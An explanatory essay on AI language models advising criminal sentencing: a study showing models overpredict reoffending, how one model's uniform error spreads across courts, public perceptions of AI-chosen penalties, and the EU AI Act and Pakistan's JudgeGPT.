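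In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Police rearrested 47.6% of them in that time. All three models predicted reoffending more often than this, while lay people's predictions and COMPAS risk scores came close to the actual rearrest rate.

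The models' accuracy was on average less than two percentage points below COMPAS's, so a study that reported only accuracy would not have shown the difference.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, the human participants, unlike the models, learned immediately whether each prediction was right, so they could estimate how often defendants reoffend. Giving the models the average reoffending rate might have corrected much of their pessimism.

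Other changes to the prompt had large effects. Adding the COMPAS score or people's predictions made the models more accurate and less biased. But telling the models to ignore protected characteristics such as race sometimes sharply reduced the number of people they predicted would reoffend.

These models are two years old, and newer ones may be less pessimistic. Models also gave higher scores than human experts in the comparison using a violence risk guide, so the pessimism may not be limited to the Florida data.

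### One error in every court

A harsh model could affect every court that uses it, not just one judge's courtroom. Suppose a region has ten judges who each sentence 100 people a year. Five give sentences that are 12 months too long and five give sentences that are 12 months too short, so the total prison time is right even though every sentence is wrong. If they all copied a model that was six months too harsh, each sentence would be half as far off, but the region would impose 500 extra years of prison every year.

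Errors that vary from judge to judge are also easier for courts to notice. If courts assign cases at random, judges should give similar sentences on average, so a two-year gap between two groups of judges shows that something is wrong. When every judge copies the same model, its errors affect all their sentences in the same way and don't create a gap.

Kleinberg and colleagues needed differences in leniency between judges for their study of bail in New York. Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have committed a crime if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could use people released by lenient judges as evidence about similar people jailed by strict ones. If every judge had followed one model with one cut-off, researchers could not have used this method to tell whether the cut-off was too strict.

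Defenders of machine advice can reply that a uniform error is easier to find and correct than a thousand different ones. Researchers can give a model several hundred old cases in an afternoon and compare its answers with the courts' sentences, but no group of busy judges would agree to sentence them all again. If the model recommends sentences six months too long, its developer can correct it everywhere at once, while persuading ten judges to change their habits might take years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that developers can retrain models to fit legal principles, a process that is sometimes more transparent than human decision-making.

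This is a good argument for testing models, but it holds only if somebody runs the test, has a defensible benchmark and can require a correction. Central control also makes it easier for new errors to spread. JudgeGPT, for example, follows background instructions that judges can neither see nor edit. A careless change to them would reach almost 1,400 judges at once. Pulvino and colleagues also object on democratic grounds that American prosecutors answer to local voters, while the companies that make their software do not.

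The error can also follow a person from one institution to another. If a manager dismisses someone on a chatbot's advice, a second employer who asks the same chatbot about the dismissal may get the same severe opinion and mistake it for independent confirmation.

### How the public sees punishment by AI

The same penalty may have a different effect if people know that a machine chose it. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well a penalty would discourage others. The penalty was two hours of community service for leaving a dog's mess on a public road, or a year in prison for starting a fire that burned ten hectares of forest. Half of the descriptions attributed the penalty to a judge and half to an AI program.

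The AI's penalty seemed a stronger deterrent than the judge's in the dog owner's case, scoring 5.1 compared with 3.8. Fairness ratings barely differed, so a belief that AI is fairer can't explain this result. In the fire scenario, the AI's penalty scored slightly lower than the judge's, but the difference was not significant. The participants were mostly friends, relatives and fellow students of the people who recruited them. In the fire scenario, those who read about the AI were also 13 years older on average than those who read about the judge, which makes that comparison especially weak.

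Other research finds more resistance to machine judges. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered a human judge's decisions, including sentencing decisions, procedurally fairer than a robot judge's. In another, a robot judge that showed empathy toward the defendant earned as much trust as a human one. A sympathetic manner could make people more willing to accept a machine's sentence without making the sentence any more appropriate.

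### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act classes several of these uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk list covers systems that help judges research the facts and apply the law to them, and systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal. In education, it covers systems used to decide admissions, assess learning and detect cheating in tests. It doesn't mention suspensions, so a program that only advises principals on discipline may fall outside it.

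The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which it names as automation bias. But an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, so European institutions that use such advice in 2026 do not yet have to meet them.

Official tools that recommend sentences still seem to be mostly of the older kind, like Virginia's risk score. Grolleau and colleagues mention tests of AI sentencing in Malaysian courts from 2022 or earlier. JudgeGPT is an official tool based on a language model, but its instructions describe legal research, summarising, drafting and translation rather than sentencing.

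Pakistan's Supreme Court has warned judges not to adopt AI blindly. IPRI (2025), a Pakistani policy institute, explains that if judges can't say how a program reached its recommendation, relying on it in serious cases conflicts with the constitutional right to due process. The court also told judges to verify any references JudgeGPT gives them and to keep decisions under human control. A judge can verify a reference by looking it up, but checking whether a proposed term of 36 months is too harsh requires knowing what similar offenders received.
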